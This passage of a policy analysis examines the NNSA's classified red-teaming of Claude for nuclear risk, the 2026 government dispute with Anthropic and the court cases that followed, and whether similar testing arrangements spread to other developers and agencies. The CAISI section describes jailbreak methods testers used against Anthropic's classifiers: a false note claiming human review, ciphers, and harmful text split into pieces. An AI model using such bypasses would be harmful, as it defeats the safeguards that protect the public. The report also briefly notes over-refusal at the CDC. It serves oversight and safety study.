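By then the agency had probably gone further than a review. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded "where Anthropic's AI model or AI capability is being used", and it issued "stop-work" orders to Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the ruling, did not give exact dates for these steps but placed them between actions that other agencies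 took on 2 and 3 March.

A stop-work order normally requires a contractor to suspend work under an agreement while the customer decides whether to continue. The NNSA therefore seems to have had at least one active agreement with Anthropic in early March. The only joint work either side has described publicly is the red-teaming and the classifier, so the orders most likely covered one or both. They might also have concerned something else, such as the supply of Claude to the weapons laboratories.

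The instruction to the NNSA's own teams was broader. Red-teaming Claude requires running it, so on a plain reading the testers had to stop too. Lin quoted only a few words from each document, none of them about testing. Still, these quotes are much better evidence than the spokesperson's statement, and they suggest that the classified testing stopped within days of Trump's post. On 13 March, Fast Company published an article about the threat to nuclear safety research.

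### Using Claude and testing it

Parts of the DOE used Claude as an ordinary office and research tool. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* lists the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory and all of Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory were trying Claude out for coding, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors and is separate from the NNSA, refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

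Agencies can usually replace a tool they give up. About 100 Treasury engineers had been coding with Anthropic's products, and a spokesman said in FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* that they had moved easily to products from OpenAI and Google.

The NNSA's testers have no such substitute, because testing OpenAI's model would not tell them whether Claude is dangerous. The Treasury no longer depends on Claude once it stops using it, but any danger from Claude remains if the NNSA stops testing it. Other people can still ask Claude questions, and the government knows less about what they might learn.

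In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a commercial version of Claude that declined some of its prompts. For the CDC this was a fault, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. But when Claude declines an NNSA specialist's question about bomb design, its safeguards are working.

The military has also tested Claude, but to find out whether it was good enough to use. Before officials could use each new model, cloud providers and the Defense Department gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. The department therefore has no reason to continue this testing once it stops using Claude.

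Trump's words can be read as either including or excluding the testing. He banned "all use", and red-teamers literally use the model. He also wrote that the government would not "do business with them again", which could well cover a formal partnership. But every reason he gave was about a supplier dictating terms to the military, and none applies to an agency checking a product that the public can already buy. This suggests that he did not mean to stop the testing.

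The broad, literal reading seems to fit the wording slightly better, but the narrower one makes far more sense as policy. Trump did not mention testing, and no official appears to have published guidance on it. The NNSA followed the broad reading when it instructed its teams. It also doesn't seem to have used the six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War", although a nuclear weapons agency could fairly have claimed to be one.

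The pause was probably a choice rather than a technical necessity. The government did not dispute that Claude stays the same once installed on the military's systems, or that Anthropic cannot see the prompts there or shut the model down. If the NNSA's secure environment works the same way, its specialists could have kept testing the copies they had and would have needed Anthropic only for new models.

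Amazon had helped to prepare Claude for government use. Because Amazon also sells cloud services to the military, Hegseth's post, taken literally, barred it from any business with Anthropic, including work for the NNSA. Lin later ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a "secondary boycott".

### The Department of Energy in court

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, naming the DOE and Energy Secretary Chris Wright among many defendants. The company cited the Top Secret testing of 2024 as evidence of the government's trust. It added that no official had raised a supply chain concern before February 2026 and that its staff still held their security clearances.

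The testing is weaker evidence of the government's trust in Anthropic than the clearances are. A government might want to test a product for danger whether or not it trusts the maker, though it would be unlikely to set up a year of classified work with a company it suspected of sabotage. Lin's account of the relationship lists the Top Secret clearance for Anthropic's facilities, which took 18 months of vetting, and a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million, but not the nuclear testing.

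On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that restored the situation that existed before Trump's post. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. From that day the NNSA could no longer rely on Trump's order to keep the work stopped, but it did not have to resume it. The injunction left agencies free to do anything they could lawfully have done before 27 February. The NNSA could, for example, have ended the partnership to save money or scheduled no more tests.

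Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August, six months after Trump's post, the day the phase-out would have ended. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the DOE and seven other civilian agencies had issued unlawful orders to stop using Anthropic's products.

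The agencies had argued that they were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping", choosing among AI models. Lin rejected this because one agency after another had cited Trump's order as its reason, and because Anthropic had lost them as customers. The argument would have fit the nuclear testing even less well, because there was no other model to choose.

Five more agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, won on this claim because the evidence did not show that their decisions were final. Lin therefore treated the DOE's orders as final, even though the NNSA had written of a pause and its spokesperson had spoken of a review. She then granted a permanent injunction, which does not prevent agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic.

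### The designation that survived

Anthropic lost its other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second supply chain designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the courts reached different results because they applied different laws. The law in the California case requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the Washington case also covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, whether or not the company meant any harm.

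The designation covers the Defense Department's supply chain, so it doesn't stop the NNSA from testing Claude. A national laboratory that also works for the Pentagon would have to keep Claude out of that work, but it could still test Claude separately. Other departments can use the same law, so the energy secretary could in principle issue his own designation, though there is no sign that he has.

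The majority's reasoning is awkward for nuclear safety. Claude's trained refusals are its main defence against a would-be bomb-maker, and the NNSA presumably wants more of them. The ruling gives a developer that sells to the military a reason to reconsider which tasks it trains its models to refuse, although it does not make refusals like Claude's unlawful in a commercial product.

Anthropic has challenged the ruling, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted on 13 November. Meanwhile, about eight months after the designation, a Defense Department spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products".

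The DOE has made no comparable announcement, and it does not appear to have published the result of the review it began in March. Mixed signals from the administration also gave the NNSA no clear guidance on whether to restart a project with Anthropic. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", while the Pentagon's Emil Michael insisted that the company was still a designated risk.

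### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government restricted Claude again in June, this time because it considered two new models dangerous. Anthropic gave few customers access to Mythos 5, its most capable model, because of the model's hacking ability. Fable 5 was a more limited version for the public. On 12 June, according to Gizmodo, the government ordered Anthropic to prevent any foreign access to either model. It was worried that foreign nationals might get jailbroken versions, whose safeguards had been bypassed.

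DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, that Anthropic had disabled both models for all its customers. The company thought the government's concern did not justify the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had been leading efforts to improve relations with Anthropic since the Pentagon quarrel, and attributes the directive to clashing personalities and a government struggling to keep up with the technology. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later.

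None of this coverage connects the directive with nuclear weapons. The directive would not have kept out American testers with clearances, but Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which could have interrupted any tests that ran through its commercial service. A copy on an isolated government system would presumably have kept working.

The June directive makes the March pause harder to defend. The government thought that access to Claude's newest models could threaten national security, and ten days earlier Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal vetting of new models. Yet in March the NNSA had apparently suspended the one programme in which cleared specialists checked Claude for nuclear danger.

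### The intelligence agencies and Mythos

Some secret work with Anthropic's models went ahead in 2026 despite the dispute. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official described an exercise in which Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had Mythos search highly sensitive government computer systems for weaknesses. Mythos found some within hours, but the official cautioned that it could not necessarily have exploited them in that time.

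Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing on 11 June, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Anthropic and the NSA, an intelligence agency separate from the NNSA, declined to comment. The official's more limited account is safer to rely on, since finding a flaw in a system is very different from breaking into it.

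In this exercise the agencies used Claude to test their own computers, so it is not evidence that the NNSA had resumed testing Claude. But it does show that government agencies and Anthropic could still cooperate on very sensitive systems in the months after Trump's order. Lin also noted that the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos in April, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed collaboration on it with White House officials that month. If the nuclear testing was still suspended by then, Trump's order alone probably does not explain why.

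### The last evidence of active testing

The latest clear statement that the testing was active was published on 20 October 2025, more than four months before the ban. In it, Marina Favaro told Gault that the NNSA had been red-teaming successive Claude models. The nearly unchanged paragraph in Anthropic's February 2026 system card is weaker evidence. The stop-work orders suggest that an agreement was in force at the beginning of March, but not that anyone was testing Claude that week.

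By December 2026 neither side appears to have stated publicly that the testing had stopped, continued or resumed.

The testing seems somewhat more likely than not to have resumed. The injunction removed the reason for the pause after little more than three weeks. Lin wrote in August that the government had complied with the injunction for over five months, and the government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. Anthropic's clearances were still in place when it sued, so a restart would not have required another 18 months of vetting. Claude had also become far more capable, which gave the NNSA more reason to test it.

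This is an inference from the agency's legal freedom and likely motives, and it could easily be wrong. Officials may have preferred to avoid a company that the president had called "out-of-control", or to wait for the appeals to end. The DOE may also have closed the project on lawful grounds as a result of its review, without announcing it.

If the testing did not resume, the gap is serious. Anthropic stated as late as February 2026 that it did not run its own tests for nuclear risk, and it has since released Mythos 5, Fable 5 and several later models. Perhaps nobody with access to classified weapons knowledge has tested any of them for this risk. Results from 2024 and 2025 would be a poor substitute for tests of these much stronger models.

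The nuclear classifier depends less on the government from day to day because it runs on Anthropic's own systems, and Trump's order did not stop the company from monitoring its customers. But without the NNSA, Anthropic would struggle to check whether risk indicators written in 2025 or earlier still catch the questions a bomb-maker would ask a 2026 model.

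## How far the partnership became a template for other developers and agencies

From the start, Anthropic has presented its work with the NNSA as an example for others. When the company announced the pilot in November 2024, Axios described it as "paving the way for similar partnerships with other government agencies". In August 2025 Anthropic called the classifier project a possible blueprint for any AI developer, and wrote that the partnership could be repeated in other fields of national security. These claims can be checked by looking at whether other developers have worked with the NNSA and whether other agencies have tested models in a similar way.

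The arrangement had five main features. Anthropic entered it voluntarily. Claude ran in a secure environment for the government's use. Government experts set the questions and graded the answers. The government kept the results. The NNSA gave Anthropic limited guidance, which the company used to build safeguards.

Later arrangements share some of these features but may have arisen independently. Several agencies were planning to test AI models in 2024, and asking weapons experts to question a model about weapons is a fairly obvious idea. Apart from Anthropic's own claims, there appears to be no public statement from a later organiser that it followed the NNSA's example, nor any public sign that one adopted the agency's methods.

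### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024, six months after the testing of Claude began, President Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, which divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies. The AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for most dangers, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biden excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work and assigned it to the DOE.

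He gave the DOE, acting mainly through the NNSA, three deadlines. By 21 February 2025, it was to "seek to develop the capability" to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. By 22 April, it was to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model, finishing within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model at the right level of classification. By 21 July, and at least once a year after that, it was to send the president an assessment that summarised the findings on each model, recommended any corrective action and judged whether the testing methods were good enough.

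In the memorandum, Biden asked for much more than Anthropic had described. He wanted facilities that could run tests with Restricted Data, automated tests that the DOE would update regularly, and an interface for human red-teamers. The DOE would also need technical and legal tools for bringing in models quickly, including companies' private models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Where appropriate, it would test a model both as it arrived and after fine-tuning, further training that could make it better at the task. The DOE would have 30 days for its initial evaluations, while the pilot was due to last about ten months.

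Some of these requirements look like lessons from the pilot. Officials who had spent months getting a company's model onto a classified system might well have asked for ready-made tools to move the next one. But they could have foreseen the difficulty of moving models without the pilot, and Biden did not mention Anthropic or any existing tests in the passages on nuclear risk.

The memorandum also required the DOE to share its results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, it would tell the developer mainly through the institute. Anthropic, by contrast, has described receiving its guidance directly from the NNSA.

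All three deadlines fell after Biden left office, and there is no public evidence that the DOE met them. The NNSA's acting head told Congress in May 2025 that the agency was red-teaming AI but did not mention the timetable. Any assessment for the president would probably be classified.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance, and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The public text of the new memorandum does not assign anyone to test models for nuclear risk. Trump did tell the energy secretary and several other officials to form partnerships with willing companies, possibly including joint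 red-teaming, but to protect American AI from threats such as theft.

Trump also ordered a classified annex, due by early September, which may still give the NNSA a mandate to test AI models for nuclear risk. The agency does not need a mandate to do this, since it was testing Claude before NSM-25 existed. But it no longer has a public assignment with deadlines and a duty to report to the president, so the work could more easily lapse unnoticed.

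One provision of the new memorandum could help the NNSA test Claude. Trump told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. But agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, and Trump listed "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible reasons. He probably meant testing products for government use, but the words could also cover testing a model for danger. He made no such exception when he banned Anthropic's technology in February.

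### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, six days after Anthropic announced the pilot, the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute would chair it, and the first members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The energy department brought ten of its national laboratories. The members planned to develop new tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises in several fields, including radiological and nuclear security.

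NIST described the taskforce as a way of carrying out Biden's memorandum and did not mention the pilot. Six days is also far too short to organise a group of this size in response to a news story. Officials at the DOE would have known about the pilot much earlier and may have drawn on it, but there is no public record that they did.

TRAINS is a group of agencies, so it has no agreement of its own with a developer to compare with Anthropic's. It is relevant mainly because it gives other government testers access to the DOE's specialists. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories in the taskforce, announced its membership in December 2024 (PNNL, 2024). The taskforce continued after the change of president, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

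The Department of Energy (DOE) had agreed to lend its expertise before TRAINS existed. Its *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), published on 30 October, announced an agreement that the two departments had signed earlier that year. One of the agreement's main aims was to develop classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks. In NSM-25, Biden asked for a plan for such tests and told the DOE to start a pilot project that could carry them out. He also told the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of whether models could accelerate cyberattacks.

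By the end of October 2024, the government intended to test models in classified settings for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The DOE and the Commerce Department were planning the chemical and biological tests in the same year as the pilot, and they may have begun before the NNSA had learned much from Claude. The timing therefore does not suggest that the nuclear work came first and the other fields followed.

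### The agreements with the AI Safety Institute and CAISI

The voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024 led to more open testing. According to NIST, the American and British institutes tested o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release in December 2024, and they published a technical report.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar partnership in far more detail than the company has ever given about its work with the NNSA. The two institutes tested Constitutional Classifiers, a system Anthropic uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. Anthropic gave them versions of its models with several levels of safeguards, from none to full. It also gave them the classifiers' scores during testing and internal documents about how the safeguards worked and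 where they had failed before. At critical times, Anthropic and the institutes were in touch every day.

In return, Anthropic learned of specific weaknesses in its safeguards. The testers could get past an early classifier by adding a note that falsely claimed a human had reviewed the request. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers, or split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but one jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards.

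The NNSA could hardly be this open about nuclear questions, but much of the difference in openness is unrelated to nuclear secrets. A tester who defeats a classifier with a false note can report the trick without revealing how to build a weapon. The NNSA could in principle run this kind of test on the nuclear classifier and give Anthropic detailed results, but neither has announced one.

CAISI, the institute's successor, came closer to the NNSA's approach on 5 May 2026, when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements support tests in classified environments before and after a model's release. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from across the government can take part through TRAINS, so the NNSA could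 contribute to tests of models from three more companies. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

But these agreements have a different documented precedent. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that they build on CAISI's own August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The article does not mention the NNSA. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which leaves nuclear weapons unmentioned but does not rule them out.

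Microsoft gave almost the same reason for its agreement as Anthropic had given for the pilot. In ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, the company argued that such tests depend on national security expertise "uniquely held" by government institutions and the agencies they work with. Anthropic had also spoken of the government's "unique expertise". Any company would probably give this reason for letting officials test its product, so the similarity doesn't show that Microsoft was following Anthropic's example.

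The division of labour may also differ. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft expected to develop tests jointly with NIST, including shared datasets and procedures. If Microsoft helps write the tests, it will know much more about the results than Anthropic knows about those of the NNSA's tests.

### The classifier as a blueprint

Anthropic's August 2025 offer was more specific than its general claims about partnership. The company promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build a similar safeguard "in partnership with NNSA".

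Another developer could build a similar classifier on its own once it had the NNSA's list of risk indicators, and could generate test prompts as Anthropic did. But the NNSA presumably decides who else may see the list, and only people with the agency's knowledge can reliably check the labels on difficult prompts. Anthropic wrote that it was making "these resources" available but did not specify whether they included the list. A developer that received only a description of the method would still have to persuade the NNSA to work with it.

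The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a group in which member companies work with outside experts on nuclear security, non-proliferation and disarmament. The forum releases the group's material only after experts have reviewed it, because it worries that publications on AI and nuclear threats could spread dangerous information or draw unwelcome attention to such threats. The news section of its web page lists Axios's story about Anthropic's classifier.

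No other developer appears to have announced a classifier built from the NNSA's indicators. One could exist, since a company may prefer not to tell users what it watches for, and the forum's caution makes an announcement less likely. But Anthropic gained favourable publicity from its announcement, so a competitor would also have had a reason to announce one. The most likely explanation is that few or no developers have adopted the method, although there is too little public evidence to be sure.

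### What other developers report about nuclear testing

OpenAI came closest to asking for an arrangement like Anthropic's. It wrote in its o1 system card of December 2024 that a comprehensive evaluation, covering both the steps of weapons development and ways of securing nuclear and radiological material, would require the DOE. Hiring people with clearances would not have been enough, because they could not have used their classified knowledge on OpenAI's ordinary computers.

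OpenAI tried to make up for some of this with its choice of experts. A senior member of its national security team recruited them, looking for relevant experience in government and industry. Each had to pass a 20-question quiz on OpenAI's risk scale before questioning the model. Like the NNSA, OpenAI used specialists, but OpenAI hired them, chose the scale and published the ratings.

Two months later, in the system card for its deep research tool, OpenAI explained that it focused its CBRN work on chemical and biological threats because they have "the lowest barriers to entry". It is unclear whether OpenAI ever got the DOE's help with a fuller nuclear evaluation.

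OpenAI arranged to put a model in a nuclear weapons laboratory for scientists to use. Kowatek's *OpenAI will offer its tech to US national labs*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports a plan to install the model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos and share it with Livermore and Sandia. The work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. The article describes the model only as a research tool, although the government would need little extra equipment to test it for danger once it was running close to people who design weapons.

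Amazon chose commercial testers. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nemesys Insights asked Amazon's most capable model 120 questions about biology and the delivery of biological agents. Three experts scored each answer without seeing one another's scores or similar cues. The model answered 78 questions directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that was necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's danger threshold.

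The threshold covers nuclear weapons too, but Krishna and colleagues report no dedicated nuclear test. Amazon added one only in its later uplift trial, also with Nemesys, and that test dealt with smuggling nuclear material. Amazon likewise says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an account of its safety practices, that it uses specialised firms and academics for CBRN red-teaming. Amazon had helped to get Claude ready for the NNSA and would seem well placed to submit its own model to the same tests, but it does not appear to have reported doing so.

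Krishna and colleagues offer their work as a "transparent template" for safety audits. A developer can copy Amazon's approach without security clearances or government permission and can publish its findings, but it cannot use the approach to learn how well its model does on classified weapons knowledge.

There is even less evidence that the other large developers followed Anthropic. Google had an outside group test Gemini 2.5 on nuclear and radiological questions and published the conclusion. xAI wrote in 2025 that it did not evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities. No public announcement of NNSA testing appears to exist for Google, xAI, Microsoft or Meta.

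The NNSA might have tested some other developers' models without a partnership. Meta has released the files of its Llama models, so the agency could run them on its own computers without an agreement or even Meta's knowledge. In early 2024 the DOE asked Congress for money to test open-source systems, and Biden's memorandum covered open-weight models. If the agency did this, the developers would have nothing to report in their system cards. Such testing would also hardly follow the Anthropic template, because the developer would play no part and might receive no guidance.

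### The Genesis Mission

Trump established the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to speed up scientific research with AI, using the DOE national laboratories' computers and the government's data, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Signs ‘Genesis Mission’ Order to Boost Innovation With AI* (2025).

Anthropic then announced a multi-year partnership with the DOE under the programme, covering energy, biology and scientific productivity. It hoped to give researchers access to Claude and to engineers who would build tools for them, including software that connects Claude to scientific instruments. It named the nuclear classifier and the introduction of Claude at Livermore as past projects with the DOE.

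The announcement shows how the safety work helped Anthropic as a supplier, because the company could point to a successful project with the department whose laboratories it now wanted to serve. But the Genesis partnership did not extend the testing. Researchers would use Claude on their own problems, including some in advanced nuclear technology, and the announcement did not mention testing Claude for dangerous knowledge.

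In June 2026 Trump told the energy secretary to use the Genesis Mission to apply AI to national security work as well. This instruction again concerns what AI can do for the government. It might bring more models into secure DOE facilities, which would make them easier to test if the department wanted to.

### The June 2026 order on testing before release

Three days before he cancelled Biden's memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

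Under the White House order, developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The Associated Press, in a story carried by NDTV, described this as vetting before public release, though the release to partners may come earlier. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models.

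As in the Anthropic arrangement, developers take part voluntarily, the testing process is classified, and a national security agency with rare expertise has a leading role. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so it can decide how much they learn.

But Trump did not name the DOE in the order. He gave the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, and required them to consult the Commerce Department and several White House officials. The DOE could join only as one of the unnamed "other agencies". The order also defines a covered model by its cyber skills alone, so a model that was excellent at weapons physics but poor at hacking would not qualify.

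In practice, the most capable models are likely to be good at both. If a developer gave the government access to such a model, the NNSA could perhaps test it during the same 30 days, the length of time Biden had given the DOE for its initial evaluations. The order doesn't require this. It would depend on the NSA and the other lead agencies, and on the terms each developer had accepted.

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order and the memorandum that followed as signs that the administration had become more careful about AI. That seems right for cyberattacks, but the public rules on nuclear risk became weaker that week, because the government lost its only published instruction to test models and gained only a cyber programme in which the DOE had no named role.

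### Which features spread

The table compares the arrangements with the NNSA's testing of Claude. "Unclear" means that the public descriptions do not settle the point.

| Arrangement | Voluntary for developers? | Secure government environment? | Government experts set and grade tests? | Who holds the results? | What do developers receive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The government | High-level metrics, guidance and risk indicators |
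| AI Safety Institute agreements, August 2024 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | The institute and the developer, with some reports published | Detailed findings |
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 (nuclear part) | Yes | Planned | Planned | The DOE, the president and the institute | Warnings of serious danger |
| TRAINS, November 2024 | No separate agreement with developers | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
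| Amazon and Nemesys, 2025 | Yes | No | No | Amazon, which published a summary | Detailed findings |
| Genesis Mission partnership | Yes | Unclear | No safety tests announced | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Yes | Allowed | Yes, possibly with the developer's help | Unclear | Feedback for improving products |
| Executive order, June 2026 (cyber only) | Yes | Classified process | Yes | The government | Assessments "as appropriate" |

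Voluntary participation and the use of government experts are the partnership's most widely shared features, but both were already in the US AI Safety Institute's August 2024 agreements, before the public knew about the pilot. Classified testing spread more slowly. Elsewhere it was still a plan in 2024, but by 2026 CAISI's agreements allowed it and Trump had ordered it for cyber risks.

The government's near-total control of the results was the least copied part of the partnership, probably for the better. The NNSA withholds its findings because of the special law on nuclear weapons information, but testers in other fields can often tell a developer exactly what went wrong. An agency that copied the NNSA's secrecy without the same legal reason would make it harder for companies to fix their models.

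Nobody appears to have repeated the sequence of secret tests, a shared list of warning signs and then a classifier. CAISI's work with Anthropic also led to better safeguards, but its testers attacked classifiers that Anthropic had already built. The NNSA's list seems the part of the arrangement most worth copying. For example, an agency that knows of a secret method for making a chemical weapon could write a similar list.

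The pilot looks more like an early result of the wider policy than its cause. Biden issued NSM-25 to carry out an instruction in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which he signed at least five months before the testing of Claude began. The DOE was also asking for money to red-team AI models by March 2024, before the testing began.

The partnership may still have influenced the memorandum's details. DOE officials would normally have commented on a presidential memorandum that gave their department so much work, and by October 2024 the NNSA had six months of experience with Claude. That could explain why the nuclear instructions are so specific about moving private models into classified facilities. Drafts of the memorandum or the DOE's comments on them could show whether it did, but neither appears to be public.
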